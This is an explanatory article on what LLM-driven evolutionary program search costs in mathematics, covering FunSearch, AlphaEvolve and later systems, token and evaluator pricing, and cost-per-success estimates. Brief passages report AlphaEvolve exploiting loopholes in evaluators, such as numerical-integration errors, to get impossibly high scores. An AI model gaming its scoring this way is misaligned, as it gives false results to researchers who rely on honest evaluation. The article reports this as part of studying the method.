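# What LLM-driven evolutionary program search costs in mathematics, and who can afford to run it

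## How the search works and what a run has to pay for

Evolutionary program search uses a large language model to look for mathematical objects and algorithms. The model repeatedly rewrites a program, a fixed piece of code scores each version, and the best versions go back to the model to rewrite again. Google DeepMind published two of the best-known systems, FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025, and open-source counterparts such as OpenEvolve now let anyone with an account at a model provider run such a search. Mathematicians have used the method to improve several long-standing records, mostly by small amounts. Reported prices for one complete search, or run, range from a few dollars to more than five thousand, and many papers give no price. The prices vary partly because of what happens during a run and who charges for each part of it.

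### The loop

A beginner's tutorial from Google introduces AlphaEvolve with the problem of placing 26 circles inside a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The user starts with two pieces of code, an evaluator and a seed program. The evaluator runs a candidate program, checks that the circles stay inside the square and do not overlap, and returns the sum of the radii as the score. The seed program is a working but mediocre solution for the search to improve. In the tutorial, it places one circle in the centre and two rings of circles around it. Markers in the file enclose the code that the model may rewrite. The evaluator lies outside them, so the model can propose any packing method but cannot alter the scoring.

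From there the software runs in a loop. It draws one or more parent programs from the archive, its store of valid programs and their scores, favoring those with high scores, and puts them into a prompt. The model replies with a new program, or proposal, which the evaluator runs under a time limit. If the program is valid, it enters the archive with its score. Systems differ in how they handle invalid programs. FunSearch discards them (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). In the Google tutorial, a packing with overlaps scores minus infinity, and a short note on what went wrong goes back to the model.

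Always picking the top scorer as the parent tends to trap a search in small variations on one idea. FunSearch therefore kept several separate populations, or islands. Every four hours it wiped the half of the islands whose best programs were weakest and restarted each one from a copy of a surviving island's best program. Its short prompts contained two parents in ascending order of score, followed by the header of a third function for the model to fill in. Later systems put much more into the prompt, which makes each model call more expensive.

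Whoever runs the search also has to decide when to stop it, often after a fixed number of proposals (ten in the tutorial, hundreds or thousands in research). The result is the highest-scoring program in the archive at that point.

### Problems that suit it, and why a construction can be a proof

The method needs objects that are hard to find and easy to check. Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should be "rich", meaning that it registers partial progress. For example, if the task is to satisfy as many logical conditions as possible, the number satisfied is a good score. They put theorem proving outside the method's scope because there is no obvious way to score a partly correct proof. They also want a program skeleton that isolates the critical part, so that the model does not rewrite code that already works.

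Sometimes the user can design a score that changes gradually. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, one of which is to find arrangements of cylinders that all touch each other. Counting the touching cylinders gives a score that changes only in whole steps. The team used the distances between cylinders instead, so that cylinders that nearly touched scored better than cylinders far apart, and the search ran faster and found better arrangements.

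An object found by search can settle one side of a mathematical question. For example, nobody knows the maximum size of a cap set in eight dimensions. A cap set is a collection of points, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found one with 512 points, which proves a lower bound of 512 on the maximum. Anyone can check the set's triples by computer, and the proof does not depend on how the program that produced the set works.

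For other quantities, an example gives an upper bound. Georgiev and colleagues studied an inequality in which a certain ratio, computed from any non-negative function f, is always at least an unknown constant C. The ratio for any single function is therefore an upper bound on C, and smaller ratios give better bounds. One simple formula gives π/2, about 1.571, and numerical searches had lowered the bound to 1.50992 before AlphaEvolve was applied to the problem. Proving the opposite bounds requires an argument that covers every possible cap set or function, which a search for examples does not supply.

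All of this depends on the evaluator being correct. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes, for instance when the evaluator tested a condition at only a finite set of points although it had to hold everywhere. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* requires discoveries made this way to have either a correctness proof that a computer can confirm or certification by a human expert. The expert's time adds to the cost, though quoted prices rarely include it.

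### Programs that build and programs that search

The evolving program can construct the object directly. For cap sets, FunSearch evolved a function that ranks points, and a fixed piece of code then repeatedly added the highest-ranked point that broke no rule. Short programs tend to produce regular, structured objects, and a person can often learn something from reading the programs. But each model call yields only one candidate object. An ordinary local search, which changes an object slightly and keeps the change if the score improves, can test an enormous number of candidates for the price of that call.

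In AlphaEvolve's "search mode", each evolved program is itself a search procedure. It is given the best object found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow model call can therefore lead to a cheap computation that searches millions of candidates. Programs that search broadly may do well early in a run, while programs that make fine adjustments may do better later. The final object is often produced by several such programs in sequence, so it is hard to interpret how it was found, even though the object itself is easy to check.

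Choosing search mode changes what a run costs, because it moves work from the model to ordinary processors. Georgiev and colleagues note that with a fixed time per evaluation, total processor hours grow in proportion to the number of model calls.

### What goes on the bill

Model providers charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. They price input (the prompt) and output (the reply) separately, and output usually costs several times more. On Anthropic's *Pricing* page, the mid-range Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, or half that for requests that can wait in a batch. The stronger Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

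In most logs, input tokens outnumber output tokens. The prompt contains the program being revised and part of the archive, and both grow during the run, so late proposals cost more than early ones. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from 600 runs, with averages of 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per proposal, depending on the task and the search method. That is about six times as many tokens as independent sampling uses, where the model writes each program afresh from the problem description. Providers discount repeated text. Anthropic, for example, charges a twentieth of Sonnet 5.5's normal input price for rereading a stored prompt. Asking for several candidates at once also saves money, because they share one copy of the context. The system in *TurboEvolve* (2026) does this, and its model charges were 71% lower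 on average for the same number of evaluated programs.

Many current models work through a problem in hidden "reasoning" tokens before they answer, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide says the company bills these as output. It also warns that a call can hit its length limit during the reasoning, in which case the user pays and receives nothing visible. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 121 runs, in which reasoning made up more than half of all output tokens. Their median run of 100 iterations used 1.7 million input tokens and about 535,000 output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, the input would cost $1.70 and the output $2.68, so input was three quarters of the tokens but less than two fifths of the cost. Pricing a run therefore requires separate input and output counts, whereas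 Oved and colleagues mostly give a single total.

Failures add to both model calls and processor time. Oved and colleagues counted 1.3 to 1.8 model calls per proposal, because of retries and because some methods make extra calls to steer themselves. Pelleriti and colleagues logged a similar ratio, with about 134 calls for about 100 programs. Evaluations also fail, and a program that hangs until the time limit uses as much processor time as a good one. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) properly counts every evaluator call, including those that crash or time out.

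Most proposals that do run don't contribute to the winning program. On the mathematical tasks in Pelleriti and colleagues' logs, the median winning program after 100 iterations was only six edits away from the seed. Across all tasks, about 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. Nobody can tell in advance which edits will lead to the winning program, so whoever runs the search has to pay for every proposal.

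Computing for the evaluator is cheap per hour, but the total can still be large. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges $0.000011244 per second for a virtual processor core in one of its services, or about $0.04 an hour, plus a charge for memory. A researcher who runs the evaluator on a laptop or a university cluster isn't billed for it, which is one reason it is missing from reported costs.

Each problem also has to be set up, which Georgiev and colleagues say usually takes no more than a few hours. They consider this short by the standards of traditional methods. They also found that AlphaEvolve did much better when a specialist in the problem used it, so the set-up calls for expertise.

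### Two formulas and an invented example

For N proposals, the cost of a run is

Cost per run = N × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price + evaluator cost)

where the token counts are averages per proposal and include retries. Preparation stays outside the formula because it falls once per problem, however many runs follow.

In a hypothetical example, a run makes 500 proposals, each with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. At the batch price of Sonnet 5.5, input tokens cost $1 per million and output tokens cost $5 per million. Each evaluation takes two minutes on eight cores, at $0.04 per core-hour, and one run in four succeeds.

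| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 10 million at $1 per million | $10.00 |
| Output tokens | 2.5 million at $5 per million | $12.50 |
| Evaluator | about 133 core-hours at $0.04 | $5.33 |
| One run | sum of the above | $27.83 |
| One success | $27.83 ÷ 0.25 | about $111 |

Small changes in the set-up change these costs a lot. With Fable 5.2 at its standard price, the same tokens cost $180 instead of $22.50. If each evaluation takes half an hour instead of two minutes, the evaluator costs $80 and becomes the largest expense. Three hours of preparation at, say, $60 an hour would cost more than six of these runs.

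*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a real bill of the same form for searches with AlphaEvolve. One run evaluated about 6,400 programs and used 300 million input tokens and 550 million output tokens. At $1.50 per million for input and $9 per million for output, the tokens cost $450 plus $4,950, or about $5,400. Output accounts for most of the cost here, at about 86,000 tokens per program, because it includes the model's reasoning and repeated repairs of code that would not compile. The total excludes the processors that ran the programs and any tokens used after the winning program appeared, and nobody running a search knows beforehand when that will happen.

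The last row of the table uses the second formula:

Expected cost per success = cost per run ÷ probability of success

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for language models answering questions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. The formula does not cover a second run that starts from the best program of the first, because the two runs are not independent.

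The result is also an average. A budget of $111 pays for four runs, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. Reaching 95% takes eleven runs, which cost about $306.

The probability that a run succeeds varies widely between problems, even for one system. Of 140 FunSearch runs on the eight-dimensional cap set problem, four found the set of 512 points, so a success cost as much as 35 runs. On a related problem, 60% of the runs reached the best possible result, so a success cost less than two runs. The probability also depends on what counts as success. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Algebraic T-Count Optimization* (2026) reports seven runs that tried to minimize the number of operations of one type in quantum circuits. Four ended at 383, two at 385 and one at 387. A success therefore cost 1.75 runs with a target of 383 and about 1.17 with a target of 385, though seven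 runs is a small sample for either estimate.

If no better object exists, the probability of finding one is zero and the expected cost is infinite. For an open problem, nobody knows whether one exists, and a string of failed runs doesn't settle the question. The cost of a successful run should therefore include the cost of the failed ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the AlphaEvolve team improved the best known result on 23 of its 67 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. If every problem had cost the same, the total cost per new record would have been nearly three times the cost of attempting one problem.

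Dividing the cost of an attempt by the average success rate underestimates the cost per success when problems differ in difficulty and the team keeps retrying the failures. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives a small example. Half the tasks succeed with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, so the average is 0.5 and one attempt at each task works out to two attempts per success. If the team then retries each failure once, spending rises by half, but the share of tasks solved rises only from 50% to 59%, because nine tenths of the failures are hard tasks. The cost per success rises to about 2.5 attempts. It would have stayed at two if every task had a success probability of 0.5.

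Huang found the same pattern in the records of an AI agent that repairs software. The agent's cost per completed task was $0.70 with one attempt and $1.32 with up to four. Each extra task completed on the fourth attempt cost about $10.

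## FunSearch: a published bill of $800 to $1,400

In *FunSearch*, Google DeepMind's December 2023 announcement of the system, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) described it as the first use of a language model to make a new discovery on a hard open problem in science or mathematics. The supplement to the research paper estimates that one run costs $800 to $1,400, although *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) lists FunSearch's cost as not disclosed. The estimate is for a run on one problem, with a different model from the one that produced the records, so it can't be read directly as the cost of a discovery.

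### The cap set of 512 points

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. The two-dimensional version of the problem fits on a three-by-three grid. Lines wrap around the edges of the grid, so three different points lie on a line exactly when their first coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 and their second coordinates do too, as with (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0). The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and any fifth point would complete a line.

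Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of ways to choose 512 of them at about 10^779. The largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 points. Earlier record-holders combined smaller cap sets, whereas FunSearch started with a function that gave every point the same priority and no instructions about combining cap sets.

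Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used the program to work out the set's structure. The first 128 points it selected had no zero coordinates, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 had five. The program's priorities depended heavily on whether certain pairs of coordinates matched, which helped the researchers write a short explicit description of the whole set. The set resembles the Hill cap, the 112-point set that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

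### Admissible sets and the growth rate

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the maximum size grows with the dimension. If one cap set has a points and another has b points, pairing every point of the first with every point of the second gives a cap set with a × b points, whose dimension is the sum of theirs. Repeating this with a single cap set of size s in n dimensions gives sets that grow at a rate of s^(1/n) per dimension. The capacity is the highest rate cap sets can reach, so every example gives a lower bound on it. The four-point set gives 2 and the Hill cap gives about 2.196. The eight-dimensional record of 512 points gives only about 2.181, so it did not raise the lower bound.

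Better bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into larger ones. An admissible set of the kind FunSearch looked for is a list of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2. All the vectors have the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must have a coordinate where their values are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022) describes a simple family whose three-dimensional member is (0,2,2), (1,0,2) and (1,1,0). These vectors meet the last condition in the middle coordinate, where their values are 2, 0 and 1.

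Each digit stands for a small cap set. Tyrrell uses three compatible ones in six dimensions, with 12 points for the digit 0 and 112 points each for the digits 1 and 2. The vector (0,2,2) stands for a product with 12 × 112 × 112 points in 18 dimensions, and the rules ensure that the three products together still contain no line. The three products have 451,584 points in total, fewer than the 1,404,928 from multiplying three 112-point sets. With ten coordinates, the same family gives ten products with a total of 120 × 112⁹ points, more than the 112¹⁰ from multiplying ten 112-point sets. Larger and better-chosen admissible sets give larger gains.

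I(n, w) denotes an admissible set of vectors in n dimensions, each with w nonzero entries. The set is as large as the rules allow, with one vector for every possible choice of nonzero positions. Tyrrell found an I(11, 7) using a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a list of logical constraints. He used this set to raise the lower bound on the capacity to 2.2180, the first improvement in nearly two decades. FunSearch then found an I(12, 7), which raised the bound to 2.2184.

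The larger gains came after people read the program. Romera-Paredes and colleagues saw that it treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and they checked that rotating the entries within any group left the admissible set unchanged. Fewer than 1% of full I(12,7) sets have this symmetry. The team rewrote the fixed code so that FunSearch searched only for symmetric sets, a far smaller space. It then found an I(15,10) with 3,003 vectors, which gave a lower bound of 2.2195, and an incomplete set of 237,984 vectors in 24 dimensions, which gave 2.2202. The best upper bound at the time was 2.756, so most of the gap remained.

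### What the estimate pays for

Reproducing FunSearch's I(15,10) search, which needed about two million programs, would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud. It would require 15 copies of StarCoder, an open-weight model with 15 billion parameters, each on its own Nvidia A100 GPU, and five CPU servers, each running 32 evaluators in parallel. The search would use 250 to 500 kWh of electricity, about 0.5% of what it took to train StarCoder.

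| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time | 15 GPUs × 48 hours | 720 GPU-hours |
| Evaluator time | 5 servers × 32 evaluators × 48 hours | 7,680 evaluator-hours |
| Cost per program | $800 to $1,400 ÷ 2 million | $0.0004 to $0.0007 |
| Electricity per program | 250 to 500 kWh ÷ 2 million | 0.125 to 0.25 watt-hours |

Each FunSearch program cost little because the prompts and functions were short and the model was small. In the hypothetical Sonnet 5.5 run priced earlier, the tokens for one proposal cost 4.5 cents, roughly 60 to 110 times as much. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a slower and better one. The later AlphaEvolve used stronger models and far fewer proposals.

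Evaluation also had to be quick. Evaluator time comes to about 14 seconds per program, while the limit for admissible sets was 120 seconds. If every program had run to that limit, the same servers would have needed more than two weeks. For the corners problem, a relative of the cap set problem, the team ran 420 evaluators, so the published cost doesn't apply to every FunSearch run.

The supplement does not give the hourly rates behind the estimate. Even if the evaluator servers were free, $800 to $1,400 for 720 GPU-hours would be only $1.11 to $1.94 per GPU-hour. Holori's *GCP a2-highgpu-1g Price* lists Google's on-demand price for a machine with one such GPU as about $3.67 an hour in June 2026, or about $2,645 for the GPUs alone. Much lower prices were available before FunSearch, starting at 87 cents an hour when Google introduced these machines in March 2021, according to SiliconANGLE (2021).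 Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* also offers most GPUs at 60% to 91% below the on-demand price when they are spare capacity that Google can take back at short notice. The estimate probably assumes a discount of this kind. Someone who rents the same hardware on demand can expect to pay about twice the top of the published range.

The estimate also leaves out the researchers' work. Finding I(15,10) was possible only because researchers had studied the I(12,7) program and found the symmetry. They had also rerun FunSearch with a modified score to get a more readable version of that program. A reproduction starts with the symmetry already in the code, so its cost includes neither the earlier runs nor the researchers' time.

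### The priced model and the successful one

FunSearch's records came from Codey, a Google model trained for programming, and the team published no price for a Codey run. In five runs each on I(15,10), Codey found the full set twice and StarCoder never did. StarCoder still found admissible sets large enough to beat Tyrrell's bound, so a search at the published price could have set a new record for the capacity.

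Five runs are too few to measure the difference in success rate between the models. If StarCoder had the same 40% success rate as Codey, it would still fail five times in a row about 8% of the time. But StarCoder is the only model with a published price, and its five runs produced no successes from which to estimate the cost of a full I(15,10).

The table gives a rough answer for Codey by assuming that every run cost the same $800 to $1,400, whatever the model and the problem, and applying that cost to the success rates in the supplement. The assumption is weakest for the eight-dimensional cap set, where the time limit was 30 seconds instead of 120 and the number of programs per run may have differed.

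| Target | Successful runs | Cost per success, if every run cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Any improvement on the capacity bound of 2.2180 | 15 of 15 | $800 to $1,400 |
| Full I(12,7) | 3 of 5 | about $1,300 to $2,300 |
| Full I(15,10) | 2 of 5 | $2,000 to $3,500 |
| Cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions | 4 of 140 | $28,000 to $49,000 |

By this reckoning, the most famous result, the 512-point cap set, cost around 35 times as much as a new capacity bound, which any one of the admissible-set runs would have produced. All 140 cap set runs would have cost $112,000 to $196,000. Someone who knew the success rate in advance would have had to budget for 104 runs, or about $83,000 to $146,000, for a 95% chance of finding the 512-point set.

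The I(15,10) figure is uncertain because it rests on only five runs, two of which succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 5% to 85%. At the low end, a success would cost more than $15,000 on average, even with the cheapest runs.

### Which parts of the method the result needed

To test what each part of FunSearch contributed, Romera-Paredes and colleagues removed parts one at a time and ran each reduced version five times on I(15,10). Without the skeleton, the model had to write code that output the whole ordered list of candidate vectors, instead of a function that ranks them. Without evolution, the model received the original prompt every time, which amounts to independent sampling. The team also tried one island instead of ten, and prompts with one parent program instead of two.

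Apart from complete FunSearch, which found the full set in two runs of five, only the one-parent version found it, in one run of five. That difference could easily be luck, although the one-parent version also did worse on the eight-dimensional cap sets. The evidence that the skeleton and evolution help is stronger, because removing either one left the average best set much further from full size throughout the run. The single-island version found large sets but never a full one.

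The team then replaced the language model with random edits, such as inserting an arithmetic operation or swapping a variable. They tuned these edits by looking at FunSearch's best programs, and still kept having to add operations by hand. Even after more than 50 million programs, about 25 times the number in the priced run, every run fell at least 240 vectors short of the full 3,003. The language model was clearly worth paying for here. Yet random edits did better than the researchers had expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary loop.

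### Comparison with a SAT solver

Tyrrell's record had come from a SAT solver, so the obvious alternative to FunSearch was to give a solver more computing power. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tried this with CP-SAT, a leading public solver. For each size of admissible set, they picked ten yes-or-no variables and ran a separate copy of the solver for each of the 1,024 ways to set them. The copies ran in parallel for at least 50 hours each.

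Without extra help, the solver found I(9,5) but failed on I(10,6) and everything larger, while FunSearch got as far as I(12,7). The solver reached I(11,7) after the team gave it additional constraints that Tyrrell had devised from smaller examples and, in his words, "a healthy dose of educated guesswork". FunSearch reached I(15,10) once it had the symmetry.

The solver had plenty of computing time, at least 51,200 solver-hours per set of constraints for each size it could not solve. If each copy of the solver needed one processor core at about $0.04 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,000, more than the estimate for a FunSearch run. The comparison on I(15,10) is not quite even, because the solver had Tyrrell's constraints while FunSearch had the symmetry, and the team reported no test of the solver with the symmetry. Restricting the search to symmetric solutions shrinks the search space for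 any method, so some of the advantage may come from the symmetry rather than from FunSearch. However, FunSearch did produce the program that led people to the symmetry.

### Later work on the same problems

FunSearch's prices and its capacity bound are now out of date. Zhai and colleagues returned to the eight-dimensional cap set with a system called X-evolve, in which the model marks parts of its program as adjustable and an ordinary search tries many settings for them. Three of five runs, each limited to 20,000 model calls, found a set of 512 points. They estimate that 20,000 calls cost about $18, which works out to $30 per success.

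That is roughly a thousandth of the figure for FunSearch, but the two are not directly comparable. The $18 excludes evaluation, and X-evolve evaluates many programs for every model call. Its prompts also specified which coordinates to compare, a hint about symmetry that FunSearch did not have in its search for the 512-point set. Periodically restarting the weakest searches mattered too, because five X-evolve runs without these restarts all failed.

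Mathematical work has raised the capacity bound more than program search has. Zhai and colleagues raised it from 2.2202 to 2.2203 with a larger admissible set. Lu (2026) then used a new recursive construction to prove a bound above 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. That gain is about four times as large as FunSearch's improvement on Tyrrell's bound.

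## AlphaEvolve: scattered cost figures and no total

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, in May 2025. AlphaEvolve has been used on far more problems than FunSearch and is now a commercial product, but the company has not published a total cost for AlphaEvolve's mathematical work. The available figures are partial: "a few USD" for one easy inequality, about $5,400 for a run on a problem outside mathematics, and the token prices that Google's customers pay.

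### What changed from FunSearch

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that introduced the system, compares it with FunSearch feature by feature. Most of the differences affect what a run costs.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines | More tokens per proposal |
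| Model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro | Higher price per token |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, scores, instructions, background | More input tokens |
| Proposals | Millions | Thousands | Far fewer model calls |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on GPUs or similar chips | Potentially far more computing |

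Each proposal costs much more in AlphaEvolve than in FunSearch, but a run needs roughly a thousandth as many. The FunSearch run that has a cost figure produced two million programs for $800 to $1,400. An AlphaEvolve run with 2,000 proposals would cost the same at 40 to 70 cents per proposal.

The number of tokens in a proposal depends partly on how the user sets up the search. The model normally replies with a list of edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement, so the output stays short even when the file is long. The input grows with the file and with any research papers the user adds. Two optional features make extra model calls. One has the model write and improve its own instructions, and the other has a model grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity.

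With so few proposals, Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating each program, but they don't say on what hardware. Evaluating a thousand programs would cost $4,000 on ordinary processor cores at $0.04 an hour, or $367,000 on GPUs at the on-demand price of $3.67 an hour quoted earlier.

Most mathematical problems need far less computation than this. In the white paper's example, each evolved program has 1,000 seconds to search for a better object, which costs about 1.1 cents on one core. AlphaEvolve can also test programs in stages, so only those that do well on small, easy cases go on to cases that need more computation.

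### What the white paper leaves out

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49, and for 56 years nobody had found a better one that could also be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. The search started with a standard optimization program and changed it substantially through 15 successive mutations. Novikov and colleagues do not report how many other proposals the search generated, and the cost depends on that number. Evaluation was also fairly demanding because each program had to handle several matrix sizes from many random starting points.

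The white paper includes charts of performance against computing. The team removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and reran it on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Results on both problems got worse without evolution or without background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication, they also got worse when the team used only a small model, let only one function evolve, or switched off the self-written instructions. But the horizontal axis of each chart runs from 0% to 100% of a "compute budget" whose size the team does not give. The charts therefore support choosing a stronger model at Google's budget, but readers can't tell where on the curves a budget of $100 would fall.

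Novikov and colleagues also tried more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known object on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. These rates don't give a cost per success without the number of runs per problem.

### A few dollars for one inequality

Georgiev and colleagues' November 2025 study of 67 problems has a short section on costs. The section's main test case is the inequality described earlier, where the upper bound to beat was 1.50992. The team chose this inequality because its score is clean and quick to compute.

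One experiment varied the number of parallel threads, each of which makes its own model calls but can build on the best objects that the others have found. The team averaged 100 runs with 2 threads, 40 with 5, 20 with 10 and 10 with 20. The results were noisy, but runs with 20 threads beat the old bound much sooner than runs with 2. Twenty threads make calls about ten times as fast as two but needed more than a tenth of the time, so they used more calls in total and saved no money. One likely reason is that a thread can't build on programs that other threads are still writing or testing. Using few threads and waiting longer therefore makes sense for someone who pays list prices and has no deadline.

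Another experiment compared an expensive model, run 20 times, with a cheap one, run 50 times. The cheap model cost about one-fifteenth as much per input token and one-thirtieth as much per output token, but it needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were equally long, its token charges were 7% to 13% of the expensive model's. The cheapest way to beat 1.50992 was to run the cheap model many times, which cost "a few USD" in total.

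The cost section doesn't name the two models, but the total is plausible. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro costs 12.5 times as much for input and 25 times as much for output, which is close to the ratios in the experiment. At the Flash Lite price, a proposal with 20,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens costs 0.4 cents, so $3 would pay for 750 proposals.

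The few dollars cover the model only. Twice as many proposals also means twice as many evaluations, and an evaluation costs the same whichever model wrote the program. Suppose the expensive model needs N calls. Let c be the cost of one call to the cheap model, k the price ratio between the models (15 to 30), and e the cost of one evaluation. The totals are then

Cheap model = 2N × (c + e)

Expensive model = N × (kc + e)

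The cheap model costs less overall if e, the cost of one evaluation, is less than (k − 2) × c, or 13 to 28 times the cost of one of its calls. With c at 0.4 cents, the limit is about 5 to 11 cents per evaluation, which buys 1.3 to 2.8 core-hours. A search that tests each program for a few minutes on one core is well below that limit. If each evaluation took five core-hours, the expensive model would cost less overall, assuming the same twofold difference in calls.

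Including a cheaper model can improve results as well as save money. Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only high-end models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. They suggest that even a weaker model adds variety, because different models propose different approaches.

The "few USD" also refers only to beating the old bound. AlphaEvolve eventually reached the best bound, 1.5032, after the team told it about an optimization technique from earlier work on the problem, but the study gives no price for that result.

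### Why the other 66 problems have different prices

A harder problem was to construct small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a subset of a finite grid with q points along each side, where lines wrap around as they do for cap sets. (The arithmetic is more complicated when q is not prime.) Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions, so its low price per call did not help. Georgiev and colleagues also note that, as problems get harder, the cheap model tends to need even more calls relative to the expensive one.

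Evaluation was also more demanding here because the team wanted a construction that works for grids of many sizes, not a single good set. The evaluator therefore tested each program on many large values of q and averaged the results.

The user's prior knowledge made a large difference. In two dimensions, when q is a perfect square, mathematicians knew how to leave about q^(3/2) points out of the set. AlphaEvolve, given no hints, left out only on the order of q log q. For q = 10,201, which is 101 squared, q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million and q log q is about 94,000. The team then reran the experiment and told AlphaEvolve that the better size was possible, but not how to reach it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a small multiple of q^(3/2) points, and eventually matched the known size. A hint like this adds almost nothing to the token bill, but on an open problem nobody can be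 sure it is true.

AlphaEvolve sometimes needed more than a hint. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and mathematicians want the set to be as small as possible relative to n. AlphaEvolve could not improve the known bound of 2.6571 on its own, but it reached 2.6390 after the team gave it working code for the classical Singer difference set construction. A longer unaided search might never have found this improvement, so its cost depends on having someone who knows which construction to supply.

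Running times varied too. On a version of the Kakeya needle problem, which asks how little area a set of overlapping triangles can cover, AlphaEvolve beat a published construction within 5 to 10 steps, or about one to two hours. Reproducing a complicated Nikodym construction from a paper took a few hundred iterations, even with hints from that paper. Converting these figures into dollars would require knowing the number of threads, the models used and the length of the prompts.

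How long a search has to run on a single problem depends on whether any new record is enough or a stronger one is wanted. For another inequality about functions combined with themselves, a quick experiment by Georgiev and colleagues raised the lower bound from 0.8892 to 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods, which repeatedly adjust a function in the direction that improves its score. When Georgiev and colleagues resumed their search, AlphaEvolve also found within a few hours that gradient-based methods work well, and several hours later it reached 0.961.

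The project's full cost also includes the model calls the team used on failed attempts. On the first problem they tried, before they had come up with search mode, AlphaEvolve repeatedly exploited errors in the evaluator's numerical integration to get impossibly high scores, and the attempt produced no useful bound.

Georgiev and colleagues also did not divide their effort evenly between problems. They report every problem they tried, including some that they attempted "only very briefly". They often got better results by searching for several related objects in one experiment, and there is no natural way to divide the cost of such an experiment between the problems. They say that when they stopped was determined by human time and the length of the paper, "not by our computational capabilities". A total cost for the project would therefore partly reflect how long four researchers with access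 to Google's computers chose to continue.

### An AlphaEvolve run with a bill

The $5,400 run described earlier, from *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, provides an outside check on the price. Its programs choose moves in games rather than build mathematical objects, and each cost about $0.84 in model charges. The run was unusually large because it combined a search for a general method of play with 50 parallel searches for knowledge about particular games. The researchers made five runs, which would cost about $27,000 in model charges if each cost about the same.

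The bill excludes the cost of running the evaluator, but the paper describes the machines. Each evaluation worker had four to six processor cores, and the researchers aimed for rounds of no more than about 25 to 30 minutes. If every program took one round of that length, evaluating 6,400 programs would cost about $430 to $770 at $0.04 per core-hour. The true figure could be lower, because many of the games finish in seconds, or higher, because the more promising programs had to play many different games. Either way, the model probably cost more than the evaluator.

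*TurboEvolve* reports token counts for a much cheaper search on an uncertainty inequality, a type of Fourier analysis problem that AlphaEvolve has also been used on. The table prices these tokens at Google Cloud's current rate for Gemini 3 Flash.

| | Game-playing run | TurboEvolve run |
|---|---|---|
| Programs evaluated | about 6,400 | 800 |
| Input tokens per program | about 47,000 | about 4,500 |
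| Output tokens per program | about 86,000 | about 490 |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | $1.50 and $9 | $0.50 and $3 |
| Model cost per program | $0.84 | $0.0037 |
| Model cost per run | $5,400 | $3 |

The model cost per program differs by a factor of about 225. Gemini 3.5 Flash costs three times as much per token as Gemini 3 Flash, and most of the remaining gap comes from the game-playing run's much longer output.

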